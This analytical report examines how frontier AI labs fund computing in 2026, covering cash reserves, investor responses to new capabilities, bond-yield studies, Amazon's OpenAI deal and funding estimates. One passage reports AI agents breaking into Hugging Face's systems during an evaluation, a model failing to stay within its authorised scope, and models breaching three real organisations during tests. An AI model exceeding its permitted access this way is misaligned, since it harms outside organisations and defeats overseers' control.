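Much of the $120.5 billion is not firmly committed. If Anthropic gave notice on each part as soon as that part's initial period ended, in January and March 2027, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, assuming the full monthly fee until the end of June. SpaceX could also give notice, for example if it wanted the chips for its own Grok models. Anthropic would then have plenty of money but would need to find another owner with spare chips.

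### Anthropic's unspent cash

At the end of June, Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Zvi concludes that it has spent very little money. The difference, $9.4 billion, is only slightly more than its computing bill for the first half of 2026, but it understates what Anthropic's computing cost because customers paid for much of it. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to ynet. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that some of the first-half surplus came from the timing of payments, so later quarters may look worse.

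Anthropic also had little time to spend its latest funding before the 30 June balance. It announced private rounds of $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, which together equal two-thirds of everything it had raised, and no lab could have built $65 billion worth of new data centres in a month.

The third quarter gives better evidence. Customers wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply, and it bought $5.0 billion of capacity at high short-term prices. A shortage of cash can't explain this, because Anthropic began and ended the quarter with about $132 billion in cash. It probably could not find enough suitable chips for immediate use at a price it was willing to pay. Lead times explain most of this, since anything it ordered in the summer would arrive in 2027 or later.

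After its November listing, Anthropic had about $249 billion before fees, enough to cover the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 three and a half times over but only 28% of its total commitments. Future customers have to pay for most of the rest. Annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that rate, revenue exceeds the coming year's computing payments, though it must also cover staff, marketing and the fees Anthropic pays to partners that sell Claude.

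Anthropic can spend less at once than its full cash balance, because some of that cash helps it secure contracts. A supplier is more willing to build for a customer that could pay several years' rent from its savings, and lenders will ask about those savings before they finance the supplier. If Anthropic spent the money on other things, its next contracts might be harder to sign.

Some suppliers are much shorter of money than the labs. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in building AI data centres, ahead of chips, in its introduction to a discussion with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Neoclouds have an interest in attracting investors, but they do have to pay for chips and buildings before their customers pay them. Epoch AI reached the opposite conclusion by studying Anthropic, whose suppliers could borrow with guarantees from Google and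 Broadcom. Both can be right, since a lab may have more cash than it can use while the company building its next data centre struggles to borrow.

Either Anthropic or Lambda can end $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion of contracts if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the buildings in time. Anthropic could use some of its own cash to pay suppliers like Lambda in advance. That would fund construction sooner, but Anthropic could lose the money if the supplier failed.

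## How investors respond to evidence of new capabilities

If investors saw a new AI system do valuable work that no earlier system could do, they might offer the labs several times as much money within months. Such evidence is called a capability signal. If investors do respond this way, a lab that wants to multiply its training budget could build the better model first and raise most of the money afterwards.

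The idea is hard to test because investors put money into AI all the time. The sum that matters is a difference:

extra money = money raised after the signal − money investors would have provided anyway

The first figure comes from announcements, but the second has to be guessed from revenue, earlier negotiations and the state of the market.

### From signal to payment

Before any extra money arrives, investors have to see the evidence, believe it, expect to profit from it, and then sign and pay.

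Investors may not see evidence of new capabilities for months, because labs use new models internally before selling them and may offer the most capable ones to only a few customers. A large shareholder can get an early demonstration, which helps a lab that needs $10 billion from one partner, but an early demonstration helps much less when the lab needs a sum that only hundreds of institutions together can supply.

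Investors then have to believe that the system will be useful outside the demonstration. A high score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is fairly weak evidence, partly because developers can tune a system for the test. Paying customers are better evidence, but most companies report revenue only once a quarter, and a cautious fund may want to see more than one good quarter.

Even a real capability may not make money for the lab that built it. A rough estimate of what it is worth to the lab's investors is:

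value to investors = chance that the capability is real × profit it would create × share of the profit the lab keeps

Suppose a new capability would create $1 trillion of profit, and investors think there is a 20% chance it is real and expect the lab to keep a tenth of the profit. They would then value the lab's share at $20 billion. A signal that raises the chance to 40% doubles that value to $40 billion. But if the same signal also makes them expect rivals to copy the system soon, cutting the lab's share to a twentieth, the value returns to $20 billion.

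How long it takes to sign and pay depends on the source of money. A hyperscaler's board can approve a bigger budget within weeks. Anthropic needed almost six months to list, and SoftBank took nine months to finish paying for its 2025 investment in OpenAI. A buyer already in negotiations can sign within days of seeing evidence of a new capability, but it may have been about to sign anyway.

### What forecasting models assume

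Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes that training spending follows a fixed path, which no single demonstration of new capabilities changes. In the report, a developer will be willing to spend about $1 billion on the largest training run by 2025, and this sum will then roughly double every two years. The growth slows when spending reaches about 1% of the yearly output of the largest economy, or roughly $300 billion for the United States today.

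Cotra's figure for the cost of one run has held up fairly well. Her path gives a little under $2 billion for late 2026, and the illustrative three-month run described earlier would cost $2.7 billion at the price Google pays SpaceX, or about half that at spot prices. Growth has been much faster than she assumed, at least for yearly computing bills:

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Time to triple | Time to grow tenfold |
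|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Cotra's assumption for the largest training run | 38 months | 80 months |
| 1.8-fold | Amazon's capex in the year to September 2026 | 22 months | 46 months |
| 2.2-fold | Epoch AI's earlier rate for a lab's computing | 17 months | 35 months |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's computing bill since 2023 | 10 months | 20 months |

The rates measure different things, and Anthropic's bill includes the cost of serving customers, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large for these differences to explain fully.

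Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI could transform the economy assumes that training spending grows at one rate until AI systems are useful enough to cause a "wake-up" among investors and governments, and faster after that. The date of the wake-up therefore strongly affects how soon budgets multiply. For illustration, a $12 billion budget that grows at Cotra's rate for a year and fourfold a year afterwards would triple after about a year and a half and grow tenfold after about two and a half years. Without the wake-up, it would take more than three years to triple and nearly seven to grow tenfold.

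If investors have already responded to AI's capabilities, new evidence may raise investment less than the model suggests. Sustaining Anthropic's fourfold growth has also become far more expensive. Quadrupling its 2023 bill of $433 million took another $1.3 billion, whereas quadrupling today's annual rate of nearly $40 billion would take another $120 billion.

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that calculates how fast AI spending grows instead of assuming a fixed rate. The model converts investment into computing for training and running AI, estimates how many tasks that computing can automate, and calculates the effect on output, consumption and further investment. Users can change the assumptions for each simulation. Investment rises when investors expect higher returns from automation, so they will fund a capability in advance if they expect it. A demonstration will therefore increase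 investment only if the capability is better or arrives earlier than they expected.

All three approaches leave out much of what slows a real financing, such as the time investors spend reading a prospectus, negotiating a valuation or waiting for a partner to arrange a bridge loan.

### Four episodes

The table lists the first large financing after each of four signals, except for Anthropic, where it lists the May round. For DeepSeek, it lists a capital spending plan because the money came from companies' own budgets.

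| Signal | Financing that followed | Days between | Sum | Main other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 23 January 2023 | 54 | $10 billion, according to press reports | Talks already under way |
| DeepSeek's R1, 20 January 2025 | Meta's capex plan, 24 January 2025 | 4 | $60 billion to $65 billion | Plans made earlier |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic's private round, 28 May 2026 | about 90 to 115 | $65 billion | Revenue growth |
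| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | First close of OpenAI's autumn round, 6 November 2026 | 64 | $11 billion | Revenue growth, and a need to cover losses |

ChatGPT is the best case for the claim that investors respond to evidence of new capabilities. OpenAI had little revenue when Microsoft invested after the launch, so current sales can't explain the size of the investment. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, says the company reached $1 billion of revenue within a year of ChatGPT's launch, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*, so Microsoft invested before most of the commercial evidence existed. But Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019, and the Wall Street Journal had reported advanced talks about new funding in October 2022, a month before the launch, so ChatGPT may have made the deal larger or quicker but didn't start it.

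R1 was a Chinese model that anyone could download, and it seemed to have cost far less than its American rivals. Many investors took it as a sign that labs would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025. The hyperscalers either drew the opposite conclusion or had already decided what to spend. Stargate's partners announced their $500 billion plan one day after R1 came out, and Meta announced $60 billion of spending four days after, too soon for either plan to have been a response. Alphabet and Amazon published larger plans in early February, after share prices had fallen, so R1 did not lead them to spend less.

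A lab that shows convincing new capabilities won't bring in outside money if it doesn't want any. DeepSeek itself raised very little from its success at the time, because a Chinese hedge fund run by its founder had paid for its work and the lab was in no hurry to sell shares. It was nearing a $12 billion round only in October 2026, about 21 months after R1, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

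Anthropic's May round followed several new Claude models and rapid revenue growth. The company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of more than $32 billion and at least a 3.6-fold increase in about half a year. Its valuation rose 2.5-fold, from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. The periods don't match exactly, but revenue growth alone could justify the higher valuation. The new models presumably caused much of that growth, in which case investors were responding to customers' demand for the new capabilities.

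GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case for the claim that investors provide more capital when models become more capable. OpenAI launched the model, its most capable public one, in September and sought $30 billion the same month. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, half its target, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. OpenAI's earlier rounds since ChatGPT's release had usually exceeded their targets, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

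OpenAI's revenue had also grown, by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, Interfax-Ukraine reports. But its operating loss, excluding stock-based compensation, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Costs therefore grew by about $4.1 billion, more than the roughly $3.3 billion increase in revenue.

The price was also high relative to that revenue: at $1.25 trillion, OpenAI was asking for about 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, while Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its own. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion, barely more than the $852 billion investors agreed to in March. By that measure, Astra had added very little to what investors would pay beyond the revenue it brought in. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's smaller losses probably justify a higher multiple than OpenAI's.

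A new model can't easily outweigh a general loss of confidence in AI spending. AI shares fell sharply on 30 October, the day of OpenAI's deadline, after a week in which investors questioned what data centres would earn, according to HedgeCo's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Several large technology companies had just reported or forecast capex below analysts' expectations. Exame reports that the same worries affected Anthropic, which had at first hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion.

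A lab's share sales also don't include all the money that reaches it. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle raised about $20 billion in November, half in shares and half in debt, and then said it had all the financing it needed for its OpenAI contract. That $20 billion is more than OpenAI itself had raised by then. It doesn't support the claim, though, because the two companies had agreed on their plan a year before Astra.

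The short gaps in the table aren't much evidence either. Labs now release models so often that almost any financing will closely follow a release. If an important model came out every 30 days, a financing on a randomly chosen day would fall about 15 days after the latest release on average, even if investors paid no attention to models.

Investors' reactions to capex plans also suggest that they look mainly at sales. Amazon's shares rose by more than 9% in after-hours trading on 30 July, after it reported strong cloud results and its chief executive said even $220 billion of spending would leave it short of capacity (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Alphabet was also spending far more than the year before, but its shares fell by 11% after its third-quarter revenue disappointed.

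### What bond prices reveal

Economists have looked for signs that investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They mostly study government bonds, because expectations about the whole economy should affect bond prices even though bonds have no direct connection with AI.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In a simple version of the standard theory:

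real interest rate = impatience + (γ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

γ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending little now and more later. If they expect to be much richer, they want to borrow now, and lenders can charge more. If they think they may not survive, they have less reason to save, which also pushes interest rates up. With impatience of 1%, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, while a 5% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2% would raise it to 8%.

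In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were wrong, a strong enough signal could cause a sudden correction, much like the wake-up Davidson describes.

Such a correction might lead investors to value AI companies more highly, but it would also make borrowing more expensive for everyone, including the labs. If the real interest rate rose from 3% to 11%, the $430 billion of construction for a tenfold rise at one lab would cost an extra $34 billion a year in interest.

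Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches a similar result through a different mechanism. In his model, AI takes over paid work, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Competition for these shares raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition.

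Interest rates may not reliably show what investors expect from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. If AI leads to much better products, such as cures that no money can buy today, a dollar may be worth more to its owner later, and people may save more. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, since their savings matter only if they survive. Both effects would weaken or even reverse the expected rise in rates.

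Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 by the labs with the highest-rated models. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains the theory behind such a test, which is that people who change their minds about AI also change how much they save and what they will pay for safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi found that the movements together left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, compared with an average yield of about 4.25%.

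That fall in yields is large, and the simple theory predicts a rise if investors were becoming more convinced of fast growth. Under that theory, lower yields would mean that each release had lowered expected growth or made extreme outcomes, good or bad, seem less likely.

The result also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) repeats the analysis and finds the same fall in yields around the original releases. It then adds releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose by roughly 10 basis points around the median open-weight release, and the total effect across both groups was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may react differently to progress by different kinds of developer, or releases may have no consistent effect on yields.

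Because there have been so few important releases, other news can easily distort the total. Long-term yields have risen considerably in 2026, for instance, but the ECB attributes this to central banks, not AI. These studies also measure beliefs about the whole economy, and an investor who expects ordinary growth can still think Anthropic is a good investment. The studies are therefore poor evidence on whether a signal would bring a lab more money, though they show no sign that past releases caused a wake-up.

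### Amazon's $35 billion

A lab could avoid much of the delay if an investor agreed in advance to pay once the lab reached a specified capability. Press reports described $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI in roughly this way. In February, while the terms were still being negotiated, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information, said the payment could depend on a stock market listing or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of work. In March, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*, stated the condition as fact.

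The contract, an exhibit to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), is less clear. It gives three ways for the payment to happen before a listing:

- Amazon can buy some or all of the shares whenever it likes, normally on the sixth business day after it gives notice.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs, OpenAI has two business days to notify Amazon, which must buy all the remaining shares five business days later.
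- If OpenAI gives notice that it plans to list, Amazon must buy the remaining shares four weeks later, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later.

The published version of the contract blacks out the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, which may be AGI, a lesser technical result, or something commercial. The better reason to doubt that it is AGI is Amazon's announcement that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Few companies would expect AGI that soon, and the contract also contains more ordinary conditions, such as regulatory approval. Weaker evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who GeekWire notes told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." He was describing deals that end at AGI, and a payment that starts at AGI is a different kind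 of term.

Amazon has since invested the full $35 billion, with $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. LiFO's *Amazon: Επένδυσε 50 δισ. δολάρια στην OpenAI* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that neither condition described in the press had been met.

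Amazon may have used its right to buy early. A funding event would have required it to buy all the remaining shares at once, but it paid in at least two parts. The split payment isn't conclusive, because some of the relevant wording is blacked out and the contract allows partial purchases when the law prevents a full one.

Buying early meant that Amazon would pay before seeing whether OpenAI's share price fell. Both parts of the investment had the same price, about $688 a share, and Amazon's right to buy at that price lasted until the end of 2028 unless the contract ended sooner. If the shares rose in line with OpenAI's autumn valuation, $35 billion would have bought shares worth about $50 billion. An investor with a right to buy at a fixed price usually does better to wait.

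Amazon had other reasons to want OpenAI well funded. As part of the deal, OpenAI agreed to spend an extra $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. The $35 billion would cover nearly three years of those payments. The two agreements are also linked, and Amazon's promise to invest would have lapsed if the companies had ended their collaboration.

The $35 billion would cover the extra cost of tripling OpenAI's estimated $25 billion training budget for about eight months. A payment triggered by a capability could therefore make a real difference within two weeks of the event. But such a contract needs an investor that can find $35 billion at a week's notice, which rules out nearly everyone except the largest technology companies. It also needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. They could easily dispute whether a lab has reached AGI, and the loser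 might go to court.

Google's and Amazon's conditional investments in Anthropic mostly avoid this problem, because they depend on things that are easier to measure, such as revenue and delivered computing capacity.

### Whether a stronger signal must release more money

Evidence of major new capabilities would give investors good reason to fund larger training budgets. A system that could do the work of highly paid professionals would be worth far more than today's AI, and even a small chance of owning part of it would justify a large investment. Hyperscalers would also have reason to spend, since a rival with a much better model could take their customers. The lab could also sell the system itself. If its revenue tripled, it might not need to persuade investors, because customers could pay for much of the larger training budget.

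However, the signal also affects the other terms in the estimate of a capability's value. If a rival can match the system within months, competition will lower prices, and much of the profit will go to customers. OpenAI cut the price of two models on 30 July, shortly before or after it received the last of Amazon's money. R1 raised the same doubt more strongly, because an investor can't easily profit from a model that anyone can download.

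A very capable system may also be too dangerous to sell widely. The lab might keep it secret, restrict it to a few customers or stop work on it, and a government might require any of these. The evidence for the capability would then be strong, but the revenue would be delayed or small. The investors most convinced by the evidence might also be the most worried about what comes next.

The safety incidents of 2026 test this argument because they were both failures of control and evidence of what AI systems could do. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, after another incident, it paused further work on its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because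 the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events delayed a product, but it is much less clear that they deterred investment. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it received Amazon's last instalment in the final week of July, according to LiFO. Amazon may have been unable to refuse payment by then. Investors had more warning in the autumn, but their reported reasons for holding back were OpenAI's losses, its revenue figures and the price, and did not include the incidents.

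Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Less than four months later it raised $117.6 billion for itself in the largest listing in history, which suggests that investors did not treat dangerous capabilities as a reason to stay away. OpenAI had more serious incidents and broader pauses, which could explain the difference in the two companies' fundraising, but the difference in their losses explains it at least as well.

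Regulation had imposed little burden by then either. Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, was investigating the leading labs, and the White House obtained a voluntary accord. Investors could reasonably assume that the labs would keep selling their models. A law banning the most capable models, or a year-long pause, would test investors much more severely than anything that happened in 2026.

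A pause also becomes more expensive as training budgets grow, because a lab with take-or-pay contracts must pay for its chips even when they are idle. At OpenAI's estimated budget of $25 billion a year, a month without training would waste about $2 billion. At ten times that budget, it would waste about $21 billion, more than OpenAI sought in its entire autumn funding round.

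## How much could be raised in three months, one year and three years

The deals of 2026 are large and varied enough to support a rough estimate. Each figure below repeats a sum that investors have already paid or uses a published limit or forecast. The low figures are mostly based on companies that struggled to raise money, and the high figures on those that did best. Neither the low nor the high figures are predictions, and the three-year figures are much less reliable than the others.

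### One leading lab

A lab can use the money from a share sale to rent computing capacity straight away. Secured loans and hyperscalers' capex reach the lab as computing capacity, so they are covered below with the cost of building.

| Billions of dollars, low to high | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold to outside investors | 11 to 92 | 20 to 187 | 60 to 337 |
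| (of which sovereign funds) | (0 to 5) | (5 to 15) | (14 to 44) |
| Shares sold to suppliers | 0 to 26 | 5 to 61 | 15 to 61 |
| Supplier credit | 0 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 42 |
| Cash from customers, after present costs | −11 to 2 | −40 to 9 | −120 to 26 |
| Total | 0 to 120 | −15 to 282 | −45 to 466 |
| Less supplier money | 0 to 26 | 5 to 86 | 15 to 103 |
| **Net new capital** | **0 to 94** | **−20 to 196** | **−60 to 363** |

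The low case is a lab in OpenAI's position that raises $11 billion in a quarter, as OpenAI did at its first close, and $20 billion a year, the target OpenAI settled for. It burns $40 billion of cash a year, OpenAI's forecast for 2027. Its suppliers contribute $5 billion a year, the size of one Amazon instalment to Anthropic.

The high case assumes a lab that repeats Anthropic's 2026 fundraising. The three-month figure of $92 billion is what public investors paid in the November listing, and the one-year figure adds the February and May rounds. In each of the next two years, the lab sells a 5% stake at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Suppliers buy $26 billion of shares and pay the further $35 billion that Amazon and Google have promised, and Broadcom accepts notes as payment for rent. The sovereign funds' contribution is based on the earlier estimates for PIF ($4.5 billion for any one company)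 and MGX ($10 billion a year). Anthropic's private rounds could have included supplier money, so the high case may count some of it as outside money.

Tripling the $12 billion baseline would cost an extra $24 billion a year in rent, and a tenfold rise would cost an extra $108 billion. A lab in the high case could pay for either, though three years of the tenfold rise would cost $324 billion, nearly all of its $363 billion. A lab in the low case could pay for neither out of new money. However, OpenAI's forecast burn already includes a growing training budget, and the company has over $100 billion of savings to draw on.

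### If someone has to build the capacity

New construction would need about $100 billion of capital for the threefold rise and $430 billion for the tenfold one. If lenders treat the lab as the weaker tenant in the earlier example, with chips that last six years, they will lend about 65% of that, or $65 billion and $278 billion, and the owners will have to provide the rest.

| Secured loans for one lab's computing | Three months | One year | Three years |
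|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $35 billion | $98 billion |
| High | $63 billion | $140 billion | $350 billion |

The low figures assume that lenders do nothing for three months, repeat Anthropic's June chip deal within a year, and repeat both of its 2026 deals within three years. The high figures start from the October deal, then assume that Broadcom's financing platform reaches its planned 20 gigawatts, at about $700 billion, and that one lab gets half of that, roughly Anthropic's share of Broadcom's capacity.

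Lenders could therefore agree to finance a threefold rise in about three months at the high rate, or about two years at the low one. A tenfold rise would take two years at the high rate, or more than eight at the low one. These estimates cover only the time needed to sign the loans, so the lead times for power and buildings are additional. A hyperscaler could shorten the financing considerably by building for the lab out of its own budget.

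### The whole industry

The industry's largest source of funding is cash from hyperscalers' older businesses. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together generated about $175 billion of operating cash in the third quarter of 2026. That total adds Microsoft's figure, from Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate*, to the other three companies' capex and free cash flow, from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

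| Billions of dollars, low to high | Three months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' operating cash | 113 to 180 | 450 to 780 | 1,350 to 2,900 |
| Hyperscalers' bonds and new shares | 0 to 150 | 110 to 620 | 330 to 1,500 |
| Loans on data centres and chips | 0 to 75 | 120 to 300 | 370 to 900 |
| Labs' share sales | 11 to 130 | 30 to 435 | 90 to 870 |
| Supplier credit | 0 | 0 to 25 | 0 to 40 |
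| Sovereign funds' own sites | 0 to 3 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 30 |
| Total | 124 to 538 | 715 to 2,170 | 2,145 to 6,240 |
| Less money passed between AI companies | 11 to 37 | 30 to 176 | 90 to 377 |
| **Net new capital** | **113 to 501** | **685 to 1,994** | **2,055 to 5,863** |

The figures come from the following:

- **Operating cash.** In the low case the four companies go back to the $113 billion they spent on capex in the third quarter of 2025. In the high case they put all their operating cash into data centres, and it grows 23% a year, as Amazon's and Alphabet's combined total has just done.
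- **Bonds and new shares.** The low case starts with a quarter in which nobody sells any, then assumes bond sales at the 2025 rate. The high case uses Goldman Sachs's forecast of $440 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2027. It adds the shares that Alphabet and Meta sold in recent months and then, over a year, their plans to sell $85 billion and $95 billion of securities, treated here as shares.
- **Secured loans.** Goldman also expects about $300 billion of project debt in 2027. The low case follows the $225 billion of data-centre financing that it counts from private investors since the start of 2025, which is about $120 billion a year.
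- **Labs' share sales.** The high case repeats the $435 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX raised in 2026, followed by two years half as good. SpaceX will spend some of its part on rockets. The low year is worth $30 billion, what SoftBank paid OpenAI in 2025.
- **Sovereign sites.** These run from the $5 billion expansion of Aligned to the whole of Stargate UAE.

The deduction has two parts. The first is money from suppliers, such as the $80 billion that Amazon and Nvidia put into OpenAI. The second is investors' money that a lab pays to a hyperscaler as rent, which the hyperscaler then counts in its operating cash. OpenAI's cash burn gives an upper limit for the second part. In the low case, the deduction cancels everything the labs raise.

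Most of this money would pay for serving customers and for computing unrelated to frontier models. If frontier developers used two-fifths of the new computing and devoted three-fifths of that to training, about a quarter of the money would go to frontier training. The industry would then raise between $170 billion and $500 billion for frontier training in one year, and between $510 billion and $1.5 trillion in three years.

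If the five frontier developers have an average training budget of $20 billion, or $100 billion in total, tripling all five budgets would add $200 billion a year in rent and require about $800 billion of construction. A tenfold rise would add $900 billion a year in rent and require about $3.6 trillion of construction. The $20 billion average is a guess, because only two of the developers have published enough to support an estimate.

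If five labs grew at once, they would soon run out of other users' chips to rent, so the construction figures matter more for the industry as a whole. The industry could finance the threefold rise in about 20 months at the high rate and in nearly five years at the low rate. It could finance the tenfold rise within three years only if it raised the full high estimate and spent more than 60% of it on frontier training.

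### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the midpoint of the three-year estimate, about $4.0 trillion, a quarter of which is $990 billion. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others at their midpoints.

| Assumption changed | Range tested | Money for frontier training over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that goes to frontier training | 10% to 50% | $400 billion to $1,980 billion |
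| Hyperscalers' operating cash | $1,350 billion to $2,900 billion | $800 billion to $1,180 billion |
| Hyperscalers' bonds and new shares | $330 billion to $1,500 billion | $840 billion to $1,140 billion |
| Loans on data centres and chips | $370 billion to $900 billion | $920 billion to $1,060 billion |
| Labs' share sales, after deductions | $0 to $530 billion | $920 billion to $1,060 billion |

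The share of chips used for training matters far more than any single source of money, and it is largely a business decision. A company that expects a better model to bring in more customers later can give training a larger share of its chips, but it loses sales now.

The most important assumption for a single lab is that investors will accept the price it asks for its shares. OpenAI's autumn target was $20 billion, while Anthropic's total for the year was $187 billion. That $167 billion gap is about three times the gap for shares sold to suppliers, the next most uncertain source.

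### The pools of capital behind the estimate

The high estimate would take a noticeable share of several capital markets. The sizes of private credit, world saving and US output below are round numbers.

| Pool | Size | What the high case takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| US investment-grade bonds sold in a year | about $1.9 trillion | $440 billion of hyperscaler bonds, or 23% |
| All bonds sold worldwide in 2026, by late October | $6.6 trillion | $740 billion of hyperscaler and project debt, or 11% |
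| Private credit funds' assets | about $2 trillion | $300 billion of project debt in a year, or 15% |
| Private funds' uninvested money, of all kinds | $4.6 trillion | $900 billion of project debt over three years, or 20% |
| World saving in a year | about $30 trillion | $2.0 trillion, or 7% |
| US GDP | about $32 trillion | $2.0 trillion, or 6% |

The global bond total is from Smith, Mutua and Barbuscia, in *Microsoft's $25 billion blowout bond puts it in AI winners' circle*. The figure for uninvested money is Goldman's, as reported in 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026).

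World saving, at $30 trillion a year, is the least useful of these tests because almost any AI budget would pass it. Households, companies and governments already use nearly all of that money to fund houses, factories and public deficits, so AI companies would have to outbid some of them.

The bond market is a better test because it is already under strain. 凤凰网 cites Goldman's count of 27 investment-grade bond sales of $10 billion or more in the US market this year. They raised $501 billion, about two and a half times as much as similar deals last year, and AI-related borrowers accounted for roughly two-thirds of it, or about $330 billion. A market that has just absorbed that much could probably take $440 billion, but it would have much more trouble taking twice that because the same insurers and pension funds would have to buy most of it.

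### Published projections and funding gaps

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates from the four hyperscalers' guidance that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026. In January they had planned a little over $640 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five technology giants. Even a projection that seemed high a year ago can therefore look too low now.

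In July 2025 analysts at Morgan Stanley projected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres worldwide from 2025 to 2028. They expected hyperscalers' own cash to cover about $1.4 trillion, leaving a gap of $1.5 trillion for outside investors, with private credit filling about $800 billion of it. If the four hyperscalers kept to their 2026 rate, they would spend about $2.2 trillion from 2026 to 2028, not counting 2025 or anyone else's sites. Morgan Stanley earns fees for arranging this kind of debt and was one of the lenders in Anthropic's October chip deal, so it had some reason to describe the gap as large and fillable.

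Goldman forecasts $740 billion of AI borrowing in 2027, which is close to a one-year funding gap. The forecast excludes neoclouds, chipmakers and power companies. Goldman underwrites bonds, which may give it a reason to forecast high, but its recent forecasts have been too low. Hyperscalers passed its forecast for all of 2026 by early November.

In the third quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. As a rough estimate, they would have to raise about $180 billion a year to maintain their current spending. That would take up more than 40% of the bonds Goldman forecasts for 2027, and the remaining $260 billion could pay for growth.

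The ECB expects investment by the large American technology companies to reach $5.5 trillion by 2030, Realtid reports. As a bank supervisor, the ECB earns no fees from AI lending and has good reason to stress the risks. Its forecast is a reason to doubt the high estimate above, in which the wider industry raises slightly more than $5.5 trillion in only three years.

In September 2025, Bain, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for its computing and would fall $800 billion short. Investors can cover a shortage of capital for some years if they expect revenue to follow, but they would eventually stop lending if revenue stayed too low.

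### Railways, telecoms and war production

Past investment booms give some idea of how much of an economy's output a single technology can absorb. The historical shares are approximate.

| Episode | Share of GDP at the start | Share of GDP at the peak | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | about 1% in 1844 | about 7% in 1847 | 3 |
| US telecoms | about 0.7% in 1996 | about 1.2% in 2000 | 4 |
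| US defence spending | under 2% in 1940 | about 36% in 1943 | 3 |
| Four hyperscalers' capex | about 0.9% in 2024 | about 2.3% in 2026, and still rising | 2 so far |

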